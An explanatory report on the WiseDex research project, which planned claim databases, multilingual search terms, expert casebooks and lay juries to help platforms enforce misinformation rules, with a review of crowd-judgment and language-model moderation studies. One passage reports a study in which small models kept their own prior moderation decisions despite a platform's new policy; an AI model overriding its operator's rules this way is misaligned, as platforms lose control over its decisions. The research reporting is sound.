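# WiseDex: a plan to help platforms enforce misinformation policies with crowds, experts and lay juries

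## The enforcement problem and the project's first plan

WiseDex was a University of Michigan research project that aimed to help social media companies enforce their own rules against misinformation. Paul Resnick, a computer scientist, led it from 2021 until 2023, the closing year given on its archived website. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the first year. The team wanted to build a large database of specific misleading claims, each with search terms, example posts and a judgment from a panel of non-experts. NSF did not fund the second phase, and the team never built the full system.

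Resnick earned a doctorate from MIT in 1992, joined the University of Michigan in 1997 and has directed its Center for Social Media Responsibility since December 2018, according to his curriculum vitae. The center had experience monitoring platforms from the outside. For example, it published the Iffy Quotient, which tracked the flow of misinformation on social media, with data from 2016 to 2025.

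Resnick's team came from three universities and a company. David Jurgens at Michigan worked on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human text. Amy Zhang at the University of Washington specialised in crowdsourcing, which here means splitting a large job into small tasks for many paid online workers. Adam Berinsky and David Rand at MIT contributed expertise in political psychology. Benji Loney came from TrustLab, a startup that sells moderation services to platforms, and had previously led platforms' trust and safety teams, which write and enforce rules on harmful content. Meedan, a nonprofit that builds software for fact-checking organisations, joined later, for the proposed second phase. Its representative, Scott Hale, had met the others through the NSF programme, where he was running his own grant.

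### How a platform finds and reviews a post

By 2022 most social platforms had some policy against harmfully misleading posts. The WiseDex team's proposal for the second phase defined a post as misleading if it would lead readers to believe something false, and harmful if that belief could hurt them or others. A platform that finds such a post can attach a warning, rank the post lower in feeds and search results, or remove it.

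Finding misinformation is the hard part. Users flag some posts, and a general classifier (software that scores any post by its similarity to known misinformation) picks out others. Staff also search by keyword for topics of special concern. The company handles some of these posts automatically and queues the rest for human reviewers, who compare each post with a long codebook of detailed rules. Many of the reviewers work for outside vendors such as Accenture.

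These practices date from around 2022, and some have since ended. Twitter (now X) stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy on 23 November 2022, according to MSUToday's *Why is COVID-19 misinformation on social media a public health concern?* (2022). Meta announced looser rules in January 2025, and a Stanford University case study found that the two companies had cut thousands of staff and contract fact-checkers.

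Precision and recall measure how well a search works. Precision is the share of returned posts that contain the claim, and recall is the share of all posts containing the claim that the search finds. Suppose 200 posts on a platform assert that COVID vaccines suppress the immune system, and a keyword search returns 300 posts, of which 120 assert it. Precision is 120/300, or 40%, and recall is 120/200, or 60%. Reviewers read 180 posts that don't make the claim and never see 80 that break the rules. Looser search terms might catch 190 of the 200, a recall of 95%. But if they return 3,800 posts, precision drops to 5% and reviewers have more than twelve times as much to read.

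Judging the posts needs a different measure, called inter-rater reliability. It is how often different reviewers give the same post the same label, beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each mark 120 of the 300 posts as matches and agree on 240 posts, or 80%. Two people who each marked 40% of posts at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 for a shared yes, plus 0.6 × 0.6 for a shared no). The reviewers' agreement is therefore 28 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 48. This gives a Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for inter-rater reliability, of about 0.58, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

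The WiseDex team argued that every method platforms use to find violating posts misses some of them. Users are selective and strategic in what they flag, and a claim that circulates only among people who believe it may not be flagged at all. General classifiers have the trade-off shown in the example above. A setting with high recall would give reviewers too many false alarms, so platforms choose settings that miss more posts. Keyword searches work well, but trust and safety teams run them only for the few topics they have in mind at the time, and seldom in languages other than English. This is partly due to limited money and engineering time. WiseDex's public summary describes these teams as short of resources for custom software or machine learning models, "despite sitting inside huge technology companies".

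Human review is also inconsistent. Reviewers work from large codebooks and additional special advisories, and they may not remember that a relevant rule exists. The team named two common cases in which there is no specific rule: new claims that no fact-checker has yet examined, and old claims that keep circulating but never widely enough for anyone to write guidance on them. Reviewers then have to apply the general policy and decide for themselves what counts as misleading.

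As evidence that enforcement was worse in languages other than English, the team cited *Study indicates Facebook is rife with bogus cures and conspiracy theories* (2020), in which the online campaigning organisation Avaaz analysed 104 pieces of coronavirus misinformation on Facebook. On 7 April 2020, Facebook had put no warning label on 29% of the English items, 70% of the Spanish and 68% of the Italian.

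The samples behind those percentages are tiny. The Spanish figure is 7 posts out of 10 and the Italian 13 out of 19, while the English one works out at 13 of 45. Facebook did better in French (1 of 7 unlabelled) and Arabic (2 of 9) than in English, so neglect of other languages does not fully explain the results. A company spokesperson objected, in WHYY's *Did you fall for a coronavirus hoax?*, that the sample was not representative. A year later, in a follow-up on Europe, Avaaz found measures lacking on 69% of Italian items, 58% of French, 50% of Portuguese and 33% of Spanish, all worse than English. The follow-up supported the general finding that enforcement was weaker outside English, but the ranking of languages changed a lot, and the 70% figure for Spanish is unreliable.

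Another part of the 2020 study seems to reveal more about how enforcement fails. Fact-checkers had already debunked all 104 items, and for 28 of the 43 unlabelled ones the debunking came from Facebook's own fact-checking partners. In those 28 cases, Facebook had a verdict but failed to connect it to the posts. Avaaz also tracked a Spanish-language meme that recommended gargling with salt water or vinegar to get rid of the virus. Facebook took down the original after Avaaz reported it, but 2,611 copies stayed up, most of them unlabelled.

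### The first plan: juries, golden sets and a forecast

Resnick's team did not begin with this matching problem. It began with the question of who should decide what counts as misinformation.

The money came from NSF's Convergence Accelerator, a programme that pushes researchers to turn an idea into a usable product quickly. In 2021 NSF divided $21 million among 28 teams for the first stage, Phase I. Sixteen worked on the ocean economy and twelve on "trust and authenticity in communication systems", and Michigan led one of the twelve. Award 2137469 gave the team $750,000 for the year from October 2021 to September 2022. It included a nine-month course in which researchers interviewed prospective users, made early prototypes and practised their pitches. Only Phase I teams could apply for the larger Phase II grants, and NSF (2021) set the deadline at 25 May 2022, so the team had less than eight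 months to settle on a product.

The team called its project "Misinformation Judgments with Public Legitimacy". Resnick explained the reasoning in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Center for Social Media Responsibility awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grant* (2021). In his view, almost everyone wants platforms to limit misinformation, but people don't always agree "about exactly which content is misinforming". Such judgments are partly subjective, so when a company makes them alone, people who disagree have little reason to accept the result. The team wanted a decision-maker with perceived legitimacy, meaning that people of any politics would accept its right to decide even when they disliked a particular decision.

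The project's candidate was a jury whose members would receive a post together with fact-checks (published reports by journalists or researchers on whether a claim is true) and other relevant material, and would deliberate before ruling. Resnick already had some evidence on lay judgment. *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) tested pools of liberal and conservative raters on 374 news-like articles under three procedures, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. In one procedure, raters viewed the article and gave a verdict. In another, they first had to look for corroborating evidence and supply a link to it. The public might still not accept such a crowd as a judge, and Resnick told the conservative news site Campus Reform (*NSF grants nearly $7.5 million to universities developing anti-'misinformation' tools*) that finding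 the conditions under which it would was a major early task.

Once the team had a jury procedure that people accepted, it would run the procedure on a large number of posts to create a "golden set", a collection of posts with agreed labels. A platform could then check its own enforcement decisions on those posts against the jury's.

Juries are slow, though, and platforms carry far more posts than juries could discuss. The second product was therefore a forecasting service that would be trained on the golden sets to predict what a jury would decide about a post no jury had seen. The University of Washington's Allen School, where Zhang works, described the service as a form of external audit. An auditor could take a sample of posts, get the forecast verdict for each, and count how often the platform had acted differently.

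The team also argued that companies would want this. If the public accepted the standard, a platform would only have to show that its results met it, and could experiment freely with its detection methods. That would improve detection and so reduce the spread of harmful misinformation. The argument assumes that doubts about the companies' right to judge were what held back their enforcement.

### What the interviews changed

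The Phase I course required the team to test that assumption, so it interviewed nineteen people: eleven associated with technology platforms, four journalists or fact-checkers, two academics, the leader of an industry consortium and the leader of an advocacy group. Many found the golden sets intriguing as a way for platforms to claim legitimacy. But the WiseDex team concluded that public legitimacy was not the platforms' highest priority. People inside and outside the companies agreed on two more pressing needs: handling fresh misinformation and covering more of what was already circulating, especially in languages other than English.

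The first plan offered little help with either. A golden set lets a company check its decisions on posts that somebody has already found, but it does not help the company find a post in Tagalog that no user has flagged. A forecasting model trained on past verdicts has little relevant data when a claim is new. This was a problem because, by the team's account, platforms could need weeks to organise enforcement against a new claim.

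The nineteen interviews are decent evidence about what platform staff would use, since more than half of the interviewees were in a position to know. They are weaker evidence about what was wrong with enforcement in general, because the team reported its conclusions without breaking down who said what, and did so in an application to a programme that rewards researchers for responding to users. Unsurprisingly, people who run enforcement also worry more about coverage than about whether outsiders accept their authority. Their priorities are evidence of what they might have adopted, but not of how much the public cared about legitimacy.

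Several interviewees suggested the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) as a model for something more useful. This industry consortium keeps a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, which platforms can check against their own content. The team decided to attempt an equivalent for misinformation, with a profile of each misleading claim in place of the fingerprint, and began describing the project to industry insiders as "GIFCT for misinfo".

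The project had adopted its new direction by the Phase II proposal of May 2022, and the university's publicity soon reflected it. *Web-based tool WiseDex combats the spread of misinformation online* (Derouin, 2022), published in July, describes a tool that supplies keywords in several languages so that trust and safety teams can flag matching posts for human review. The article does not mention juries, which had been the centre of the announcement eight months earlier.

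Lay juries remained part of the project. The team finished its surveys on which kinds of jury people would accept and used the results in the new design. Juries still had the final word on whether something was misleading and harmful, but an expert now assembled the evidence for them. They would also rule on claims, such as the claim that vaccines suppress the immune system, rather than on individual posts as in the first plan, which relied on software to predict their rulings on other posts. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether a given post made the claim.

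The team dropped the forecasting service after building an initial version, and golden sets were no longer the main product. The WiseDex proposal still included an outside audit of platforms, which had been part of the golden sets' purpose. It would publish monthly benchmark datasets of public posts, labelled with the claims they contained, and report cards on how often and how quickly each platform acted on those posts. Paid reviewers would label the posts by matching them to claims, whereas the first plan had relied on a forecast of a jury's opinion.

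## Turning a policy into searchable claims

WiseDex's May 2022 proposal, *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*, uses the false claim that COVID vaccines suppress people's immune response as its running example. To get posts making this claim into a platform's review queue, the team had to connect the claim both to the platform's policy and to words that a search tool could find.

### From a policy to a single claim

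A platform's misinformation policy starts as a general rule against harmfully misleading posts. Some platforms add a condition about the author's stance, for example that the post asserts the claim outright. Policy staff then divide the rule into topics and subtopics, forming what the WiseDex team called a policy tree. Twitter's published guideline had a parent topic of harmful COVID misinformation, with subtopics that included allegations of a "deliberate conspiracy by malicious and/or powerful forces" and posts that "misrepresent the protective effect of vaccines". At the tips of the tree are single claims, such as the immune-response claim, which fits most naturally under vaccine protection. The team had seen guidelines that gave a few such claims as examples, but none that tried to list many of them to aid detection.

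Policy staff keep dividing topics until each has policy homogeneity, meaning that all posts matching it are similarly misleading and harmful. They do this because a platform attaches an enforcement action to each branch. Twitter, for example, removed posts alleging a deliberate conspiracy but only put information labels on posts that misrepresented vaccine protection. If a topic mixed the two, a reviewer couldn't tell from a match which action to take.

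Sometimes a platform wants to treat all posts on a topic the same way, with one exception. For example, it might label posts that make the immune-response claim but remove those that use it to tell cancer patients to refuse the vaccine. It can add a branch, which the team called a carveout, for the posts it wants to remove. The branch's action overrides the one above it.

Platforms also divide their policies differently. WiseDex would handle this with a unified tree that includes every distinction any participating platform makes. For example, one platform might exempt personal stories ("I've been ill constantly since my booster") while another treats them like any other assertion. The tree would have separate branches for stories and assertions, and the second platform would assign both the same action. Posts in one branch could therefore violate one platform's rules and not another's, but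 no branch would mix violating and acceptable posts on the same platform.

Working groups of eight to ten people, including platform policy staff and outside experts, would build these trees for health, elections, climate change and conflict between social groups. The groups would include all available criteria without deciding which ones platforms should use. Each platform could then hide any criteria irrelevant to it.

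The drawback of this approach is that the number of claims multiplies. Three independent yes-or-no distinctions could split one claim into eight, each needing its own search terms and examples. Hiding branches makes the tree simpler for a platform but doesn't reduce the work of filling in the profiles. The working groups were part of the second phase, which was not funded, so nobody knows how large a unified tree would have become.

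The database entry for each claim is its claim profile. The finished profile for the immune-response claim would contain:

- search terms in several languages, each with an estimate of its precision
- an estimate of how common the claim currently is on public platforms
- arguments and evidence about the claim, with a judgment under each policy criterion
- a few borderline posts, with explanations of why they do or don't make the claim
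- a larger set of labelled posts without explanations, and a classifier trained on them.

### Finding and formulating claims

Stage 1 would collect fact-checks, which Meedan's Fetch software already gathered from more than 40 sources. When a new one arrived, a worker would check whether the database had a profile for its claim. If it did, the worker would add the fact-check to the profile, which could prompt a new judgment or new search terms. Otherwise the fact-check would go into a pool of candidates.

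The pool would also include posts, since many claims have no fact-check. Some would come from reviewers working on the project's own datasets, and others from tiplines, which Meedan ran for about two dozen fact-checking organisations so that the public could send in suspicious content. The team would also pay people to search Twitter and YouTube. Each searcher would have to find a query for which at least two of the first ten results qualified for a new profile. A post would qualify if it matched no existing profile and the searcher thought some people might consider it harmful misinformation.

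As the database grows, searchers should take longer to find two uncovered posts in ten. The team planned to track search time as a sign of how complete the database was. This sign is ambiguous, because searches also take longer when searchers run out of ideas.

In stage 2, a more skilled worker turns the material into a claim. In the proposal's example, a worker notices several posts about "negative efficacy", the idea that vaccination makes people more likely to catch COVID, along with a related Reuters fact-check. The worker then formulates the claim that COVID vaccines suppress people's immune response. Software groups similar posts, suggests keywords and retrieves earlier decisions on similar material.

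The worker then has to look for counter-examples, posts that match the claim but deserve different treatment under the policy. For example, a post saying that a booster weakens immunity for a day and one saying that it permanently destroys the immune system might both match, but believing the second could do far more harm. The worker would then narrow or split the claim. The worker should pass the claim on only after looking for such posts and finding none.

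This is probably the hardest job in the process, and it requires logical skill and a good knowledge of platform policies. The team expected to promote people who had done well at searching and reviewing. It reported no trial of this stage.

In stage 3, an expert assembles the evidence and a lay jury judges the claim. Either can send the claim back to stage 2 if they find that it covers posts the policy treats differently.

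### Search terms and examples

Stage 4 produces the search terms. Software would suggest queries in each language by extracting keywords from matching posts and by using a language model trained on human searchers' queries. The team would keep a query if at least 10% of the posts it returned matched the claim. To estimate this share, software would run the query and pass the results to a classifier built for that one claim. Human reviewers would train the classifier by labelling the posts whose classifications were least certain, a technique called active learning. As more matching posts accumulated, the software would extract keywords again and suggest further queries.

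Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as a match. The team had a procedure, called Active Crowd Training, for choosing examples to teach them. Several reviewers study the examples chosen so far and label new posts. The post they disagree on most becomes the next example. A jury of raters decides whether it matches the claim and writes an explanation, and the process repeats. Ideally this yields pairs of posts with very similar wording, only one of which makes the claim, such as "the vaccine wrecks your immune system" and "my aunt thinks the vaccine wrecks your immune system".

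The team piloted only the query writing. It hired workers on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, to find queries for six claims in ten languages, including English, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Tagalog. The workers came up with new queries specific to the claims in all ten languages. A separate group of annotators found that 15–60% of the tweets that some of these queries retrieved were directly related to the claims.

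At the minimum, where 10% of the posts a query returns are matches, reviewers read ten posts for each match. They read about seven at 15% and fewer than two at 60%. On these numbers, the pilot queries were comfortably good enough to use.

These numbers probably overstate how well the queries work. They cover "some" of the queries, and the team gave no figure for the rest. They also count tweets "directly related" to a claim, not just tweets that make it, so a tweet debunking the immune-response claim would count.

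The team also reported no recall figure, which is a bigger gap. It had defined a searchable claim as one whose queries return the vast majority of matching posts, and precision doesn't measure that. Suppose again that 200 posts make the immune-response claim. A narrow query that returns 20 posts, 12 of them matches, would equal the pilot's best precision of 60% but miss 188 of the 200. Combining many queries in a profile would help, but how much is unknown. According to WiseDex's archived site, the team kept working on multilingual keywords after NSF turned down the second phase.

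The speed of the process is also unknown. The team planned to measure how long it took to go from first seeing a new claim to finishing its profile, and how many public posts had made the claim by then. Platforms could need weeks, so a process with four stages and a jury would have had to be fairly quick to improve on that.

### How platforms would use the profiles

The simplest use needs only the search tool that most trust and safety teams already have. A platform would set minimum levels for precision and for how common a claim is, run every query that met them, and send the results to its reviewers. Posts about vaccines and immune response would reach the queue this way.

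Platforms willing to do more engineering could send the text of each post to a claim matcher, which would return the most likely claims, if any, each with a confidence score. It would process each post once, whereas keyword search might run thousands of queries over it. TrustLab already offered a version that matched posts to published fact-checks.

A third tool, the reviewer assistant, was for the person reading the queue. For a post about vaccines and immunity, it would search the profiles and suggest the immune-response claim, so that the reviewer only had to decide whether the post made it. The team based this on the psychological finding that people recognise things more easily than they recall them. If the right claim isn't among the suggestions, however, the reviewer has to rely on memory again and may be more inclined to let the post through.

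The team planned several versions of the assistant because platforms use their own reviewing software and were reluctant to modify it. In the simplest, the reviewer would paste a post into a separate browser tab. More advanced versions would highlight suspect posts in the queue or fill in the reviewer's judgment automatically.

The project would have run its own review operation to label its benchmark datasets, with the same kind of outside vendors that the platforms use. The posts would come from sites such as Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. When reviewers disagreed about a match, the claim would go back for better wording or examples.

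These datasets could have supplied the missing recall figure by showing how many of the labelled posts the search terms found. But the reviewers would have used the assistant while labelling, so any post that both the assistant and the reviewer missed would not have been counted.

To make the report cards, the project would collect posts soon after publication and check them again later. For each language, it could then calculate what share of the posts that should have had a warning label under the platform's own policy got one within an hour, a day or three days. It could do the same for removals. The method works only on public posts. It also can't detect everything a platform does to those posts, so a platform that ranked a post lower in people's feeds would appear to have done nothing.

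### How far a claim resembles a fingerprint

WiseDex's public summary, *Enabling Fast, Comprehensive Misinformation Enforcement*, compares claim profiles with the fingerprints in GIFCT's database of terrorist content and in a similar one for child sexual abuse images. These fingerprints are perceptual hashes, short codes computed from an image so that near-identical copies get similar codes. The comparison holds for sharing, since one organisation does the identifying and many platforms benefit. The summary notes that matching is harder for misinformation.

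It's harder because a fingerprint identifies a particular file, while people can reword a claim, quote it, mock it or argue against it. *Angry but Accurate* (Choi and Ferrara, 2026) took 15,374 false claims about COVID and used keyword ranking to retrieve the 100 most relevant tweets for each. A language model then classified each tweet as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. Of the 264,737 tweets that took a side, 68,815, or about 26%, opposed the claim. That figure is rough, because the classifier was right about 83% of the time on test data. Still, a platform that treated every keyword match like a fingerprint match would punish many people for correcting misinformation. Tone doesn't help much in telling the two groups apart, as the opposing tweets were slightly angrier and sadder on average.

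Rewording causes the opposite problem, which is missed posts. In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) followed COVID conspiracy claims on Twitter for almost three years. (Hale is the Meedan researcher who joined WiseDex.) Among claims that lasted beyond the first day, those whose wording drifted early survived 27% longer than those that didn't drift. The study found posts using a fixed set of 37 search patterns, so it missed versions that didn't match them, and the true amount of rewording is probably higher.

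The claim matcher would also have lacked context, because it was to receive only a post's text. A joke and a sincere assertion can have identical text. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes software for writing fact-checking notes on X that has the model first read the thread and top comments and look for signs that the account is a parody. The matcher would also have missed pictures and video. In a large collection of posts that fact-checkers had linked to claims, about 15% of the links depended on an image or video (Peng, Moro and colleagues, *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, 2025).

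### What language models can do now

Peng and colleagues ran a contest on the task WiseDex had planned for its claim matcher. Given a social media post, each system had to pick ten candidates from a database of fact-checked claims, and it succeeded if at least one matched the post. The best system succeeded for 96% of posts when post and claim were in the same language, and for 86% when the languages could differ. A standard keyword-ranking method succeeded for 81% and 60%. That is a big improvement for the posts that platforms handled worst. Systems generally did worse in Polish and Turkish, which were absent from the training data.

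However, every post in the contest had a matching claim somewhere in the database. Most posts on a real platform match nothing, so software also has to reject wrong candidates. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on this step in 20 languages. Only 16% of the retrieved post-claim pairs were relevant, about the same as the low end of the WiseDex pilot. The best models scored above 80% on Macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to finding relevant pairs and rejecting irrelevant ones. They did worse in languages with little training data, though translation into English helped. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025) found that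 instructions borrowed from related tasks, such as detecting paraphrases, also work for matching claims.

A model that rejects irrelevant posts would reduce how many posts reviewers read to find each match in keyword search results. A query at the 10% floor might return 1,000 posts, 100 of them matches. A filter that keeps 90% of the matches and wrongly keeps 10% of the rest would leave 180 posts, half of them matches. Reviewers would read two posts per match instead of ten, but would miss ten matches. A platform could then use much looser queries, which should raise recall. Cheng and colleagues used a small OpenAI model this way, and it discarded 22% of the posts from their keyword search as irrelevant.

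Formulating claims looks harder to automate. Cheng and colleagues used software to group similar posts and treated each group as one claim. One group contained both a post accusing the national media of pretending that child sex trafficking doesn't exist and a post accusing the Democratic Party of using child trafficking as a cover. A platform might well treat them differently, so grouping by similarity doesn't guarantee policy homogeneity. A worker, or a model given the policy, would still have to search for counter-examples.

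A more radical option is to skip the database and give a model the policy itself. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does this: a developer supplies a written policy, and the model returns a decision with reasons. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested the general approach on posts from the social network Bluesky. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of those that broke the rules, and 55% of the posts it flagged were actual violations. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged no posts but found only 12% of the violations. Only 2.7% of the sample broke the rules, so the 67% and 12% figures are based on fewer than 30 posts.

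Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and brought their decisions closer to human ones. This supports WiseDex's premise that specific guidance works better than a general policy. Giving Gemini examples of past decisions worked about as well as giving it rules, but cost almost three times as much. However, the test covered content such as nudity, threats and rudeness rather than misinformation, which a model may also need outside evidence to judge.

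Written rules always leave some cases open, and the model then has to decide them without guidance, as *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) argues in a study of reclaimed slurs. Even when the rules are clear, a model may repeat the decisions it would make without them. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested how two small open models judged health claims, first without a policy and then with a stricter or looser one. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reversed only 10% of its decisions to allow a claim under the stricter policy, and 69% of its decisions to remove one under the looser policy. The 10% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the test seems to have included every claim the model had allowed, and some of those would be acceptable under the stricter policy too.

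If larger models have even a mild version of this tendency, WiseDex's division of labour has an advantage. The model would only have to identify posts claiming that vaccines suppress the immune response. Each platform would already have chosen how to handle those posts, and could change that choice without retraining or re-instructing the model.

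## Expert casebooks and lay juries

In stage 3, an expert and a lay jury would decide whether a newly formulated claim was misleading and how much harm it could do.

### How a jury would judge a claim

The expert compiles a casebook, which sets out arguments about whether the claim meets each policy criterion and links to evidence for them. WiseDex borrowed Wikipedia's rule of "no original research", so the expert could link to trustworthy sources, including fact-checks, but could not interview people or write new reports. In a pilot test, an epidemiologist called the immune-response claim misleading because vaccines don't suppress the immune system the way chemotherapy does, and because immune response improves for at least several months after vaccination. The epidemiologist supported the first point with a Reuters fact-check and the second with a page from the US Centers for Disease Control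 and Prevention.

The project would choose jurors to represent the important viewpoints on a topic, including both Republicans and Democrats if the topic divides Americans by party. Before seeing the casebook, each juror would record a gut feeling about how likely the claim is to be true. The team wanted this rating because platforms may not worry about a harmful claim that nobody would believe, such as that the president is a robot controlled by Martians.

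The team also planned to test whether these ratings were valid. Reminding people to think about accuracy can make them less willing to share false posts, and the team expected the reminder to work best on implausible claims. It would show claims to people online, remind half the people about accuracy, and check whether the reminder reduced sharing most for the claims jurors had found least plausible.

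The jurors then discuss the casebook and give their final judgments. Most are a yes or no on a single criterion, such as whether the claim is misleading. Harm is a matter of degree, so the jury gives an interval on a scale from 1 to 100. In a method called Goldilocks, jurors set the lower and upper bounds by comparing the claim with other claims. For example, they might decide that the immune-response claim would do more harm than a claim rated 35 and less than one rated 70. The interval gives a platform a rough measure of how serious the claim is, and its width shows how precisely the jury could place it.

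The jury can return a casebook that it finds incomplete or biased, just as it can send a faulty claim back to stage 2.

Casebooks would be public, so outsiders could appeal. They could argue that the casebook left out arguments or evidence, that new evidence contradicts it, or that some posts match the claim without breaking the policy. They would have to supply links or example posts. A small panel would reject frivolous appeals. For the rest, an expert would consider changing the casebook, and a new jury would judge the claim.

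The team tested only the expert's part. It hired six epidemiologists through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and they spent an average of 49 minutes each assembling a casebook. They generally rated each other's work favourably, though they sometimes suggested adding arguments or evidence to avoid an appearance of bias. The team also learned that an expert should sometimes include an argument that has no trustworthy evidence, link to the best evidence available, and explain what is wrong with it. Otherwise, a juror who has heard the argument elsewhere might suspect the expert of hiding it.

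The pilot suggests that expert time would not have been a serious obstacle. The team aimed to profile at least 400 claims in the first year of Phase II and another 1,000 in the second. At 49 minutes each, 1,400 casebooks would take about 1,140 hours, or roughly a third of one person's working time over the two years. The epidemiologists approved of each other's casebooks, but that is weak evidence that a politically mixed jury would find them fair. Casebooks on elections or conflict between social groups would probably be harder to write, because those topics have fewer agreed-upon sources.

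### Are lay judgments accurate?

The team reported no trial in which a jury used a casebook. The closest evidence comes from studies in which paid online workers individually rated news articles.

The most relevant study is Resnick's own work on informed crowds, *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), which reports results for 368 articles. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each article from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). One group only read the article, a second had to search for evidence, and a third reviewed up to four of the searchers' links, which the researchers picked to include the favourites of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each article got 54 ratings under each procedure, 18 from each political group.

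There was no answer key, so four journalists rated the same articles, and the study measured how well a panel's average rating correlated with the rating of a journalist outside the panel. The correlation was 0.65 for a single journalist, 0.73 for a panel of three journalists, and 0.74 for a panel of eighteen lay raters who had searched for evidence.

| What the lay raters did | Raters needed to match one journalist | To match two | To match three | Correlation between liberal and conservative averages |
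| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 | 0.82 |
| Searched for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Reviewed links others had found | 4 | 14 | More than 54 | 0.90 |

WiseDex's jurors would all have read the same casebook, so they would have been most like the raters in the bottom row. Those raters agreed with each other most, including across party lines, but large panels of them did worse than panels of searchers. Resnick and colleagues attribute this to people making the same mistakes when they look at the same evidence, since averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares. A casebook could therefore make a jury more united without making it more accurate. An expert would presumably choose better evidence than crowd workers did, which might outweigh this. Letting jurors do some of their own searching would have been an easy safeguard, and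 Resnick and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

Searching may also look better than it is. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read the article, so the searchers may have been more diligent to begin with. On 109 political articles, even 54 searchers did not match three journalists.

Using journalists as the standard also makes it hard to compare liberal and conservative searchers. Seven liberal searchers were enough to match three journalists, while eighteen conservative searchers could not match two. The liberals may have been better judges, or they may have shared a bias with the journalists, and the study offers no way to tell which. Facebook funded the study, and Resnick had been a paid consultant to the company until May 2020.

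Raters had much less to do in a second study from the same period, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). The 1,128 Americans who took part saw only the headlines and opening sentences of 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. (Resnick and colleagues used most of the same articles.) Three professional fact-checkers researched each article in full. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, and all three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time.

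When raters could see the publisher's name, a politically balanced crowd of eight agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, and a crowd of 22 did better. Given one true article and one that was not true, a crowd of 26 would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and between 74% and 78% for those on which they disagreed.

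However, Allen and colleagues' comparison with fact-checkers favored the crowd, because they compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers but each fact-checker with only one other. An average is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to match. Resnick and colleagues point out that when both are compared with a single fact-checker, a crowd of fifty does slightly worse than one fact-checker.

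They also discuss a less favourable study by Godel and colleagues, in which crowds of 25 matched the majority view of journalists on 62% of articles and a single journalist matched it on 69%. With only 135 articles, that gap could easily be due to chance. But Godel's raters judged articles within three days of publication, while the other two studies used articles that were weeks or months old. If crowds do worse before corrections have appeared, juries would be least reliable on new claims, which were one of the platforms' two main concerns. A casebook would help only if the expert could find good evidence so soon.

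Newer research is mixed. In *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment*, Kruger, Howe and Saletta (2026) trained volunteers to report misinformation from their own feeds during Australia's 2025 federal election. Over six weeks, 90 active volunteers submitted 592 posts and made more than 3,000 assessments. They found every major election story that the Australian Associated Press fact-checked in that period, a good result for finding claims.

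There is much less evidence on their accuracy. A postgraduate researcher checked 30 posts that the volunteers had labelled false or true and agreed with the labels 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.42, which implies that chance would have produced about 67% agreement. This is largely because the volunteers had labelled 24 of the 30 posts false. The volunteers also leaned left and could see each other's classifications before giving their own.

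Large platforms have meanwhile begun using crowd judgment. On X, Community Notes lets users write fact-checks and shows them once a diverse group of users has rated them helpful. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems. According to *Trust the crowd*, crowdsourced fact-checks reduce people's confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones. But *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) fed simulated ratings into X's published algorithm and found that its output was highly sensitive to raters' biases. Community Notes users also choose what to rate. WiseDex would have avoided that part of the problem by assigning claims to jurors, though the jurors could still have been biased.

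It is also unclear whether letting jurors discuss cases would improve their verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which one minute of discussion in small groups made the groups' combined answers more accurate. But Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, describe critics who think discussion helps only slightly, and only under ideal conditions that groups rarely meet.

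### Would the public accept a jury?

Another reason to let jurors talk was that people seemed to trust juries more when they did. In Phase I the team ran two online surveys, of 676 and 660 people, with quotas to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Respondents rated the legitimacy of different panels that might decide whether to label a post harmfully misleading. They considered unqualified lay juries that didn't discuss the content less legitimate than experts. They considered lay juries that had some relevant knowledge and could talk to each other as legitimate as experts who worked separately. Republicans trusted every kind of panel less than Democrats did, and preferred juries with members from both parties, which Democrats thought no better than randomly selected ones.

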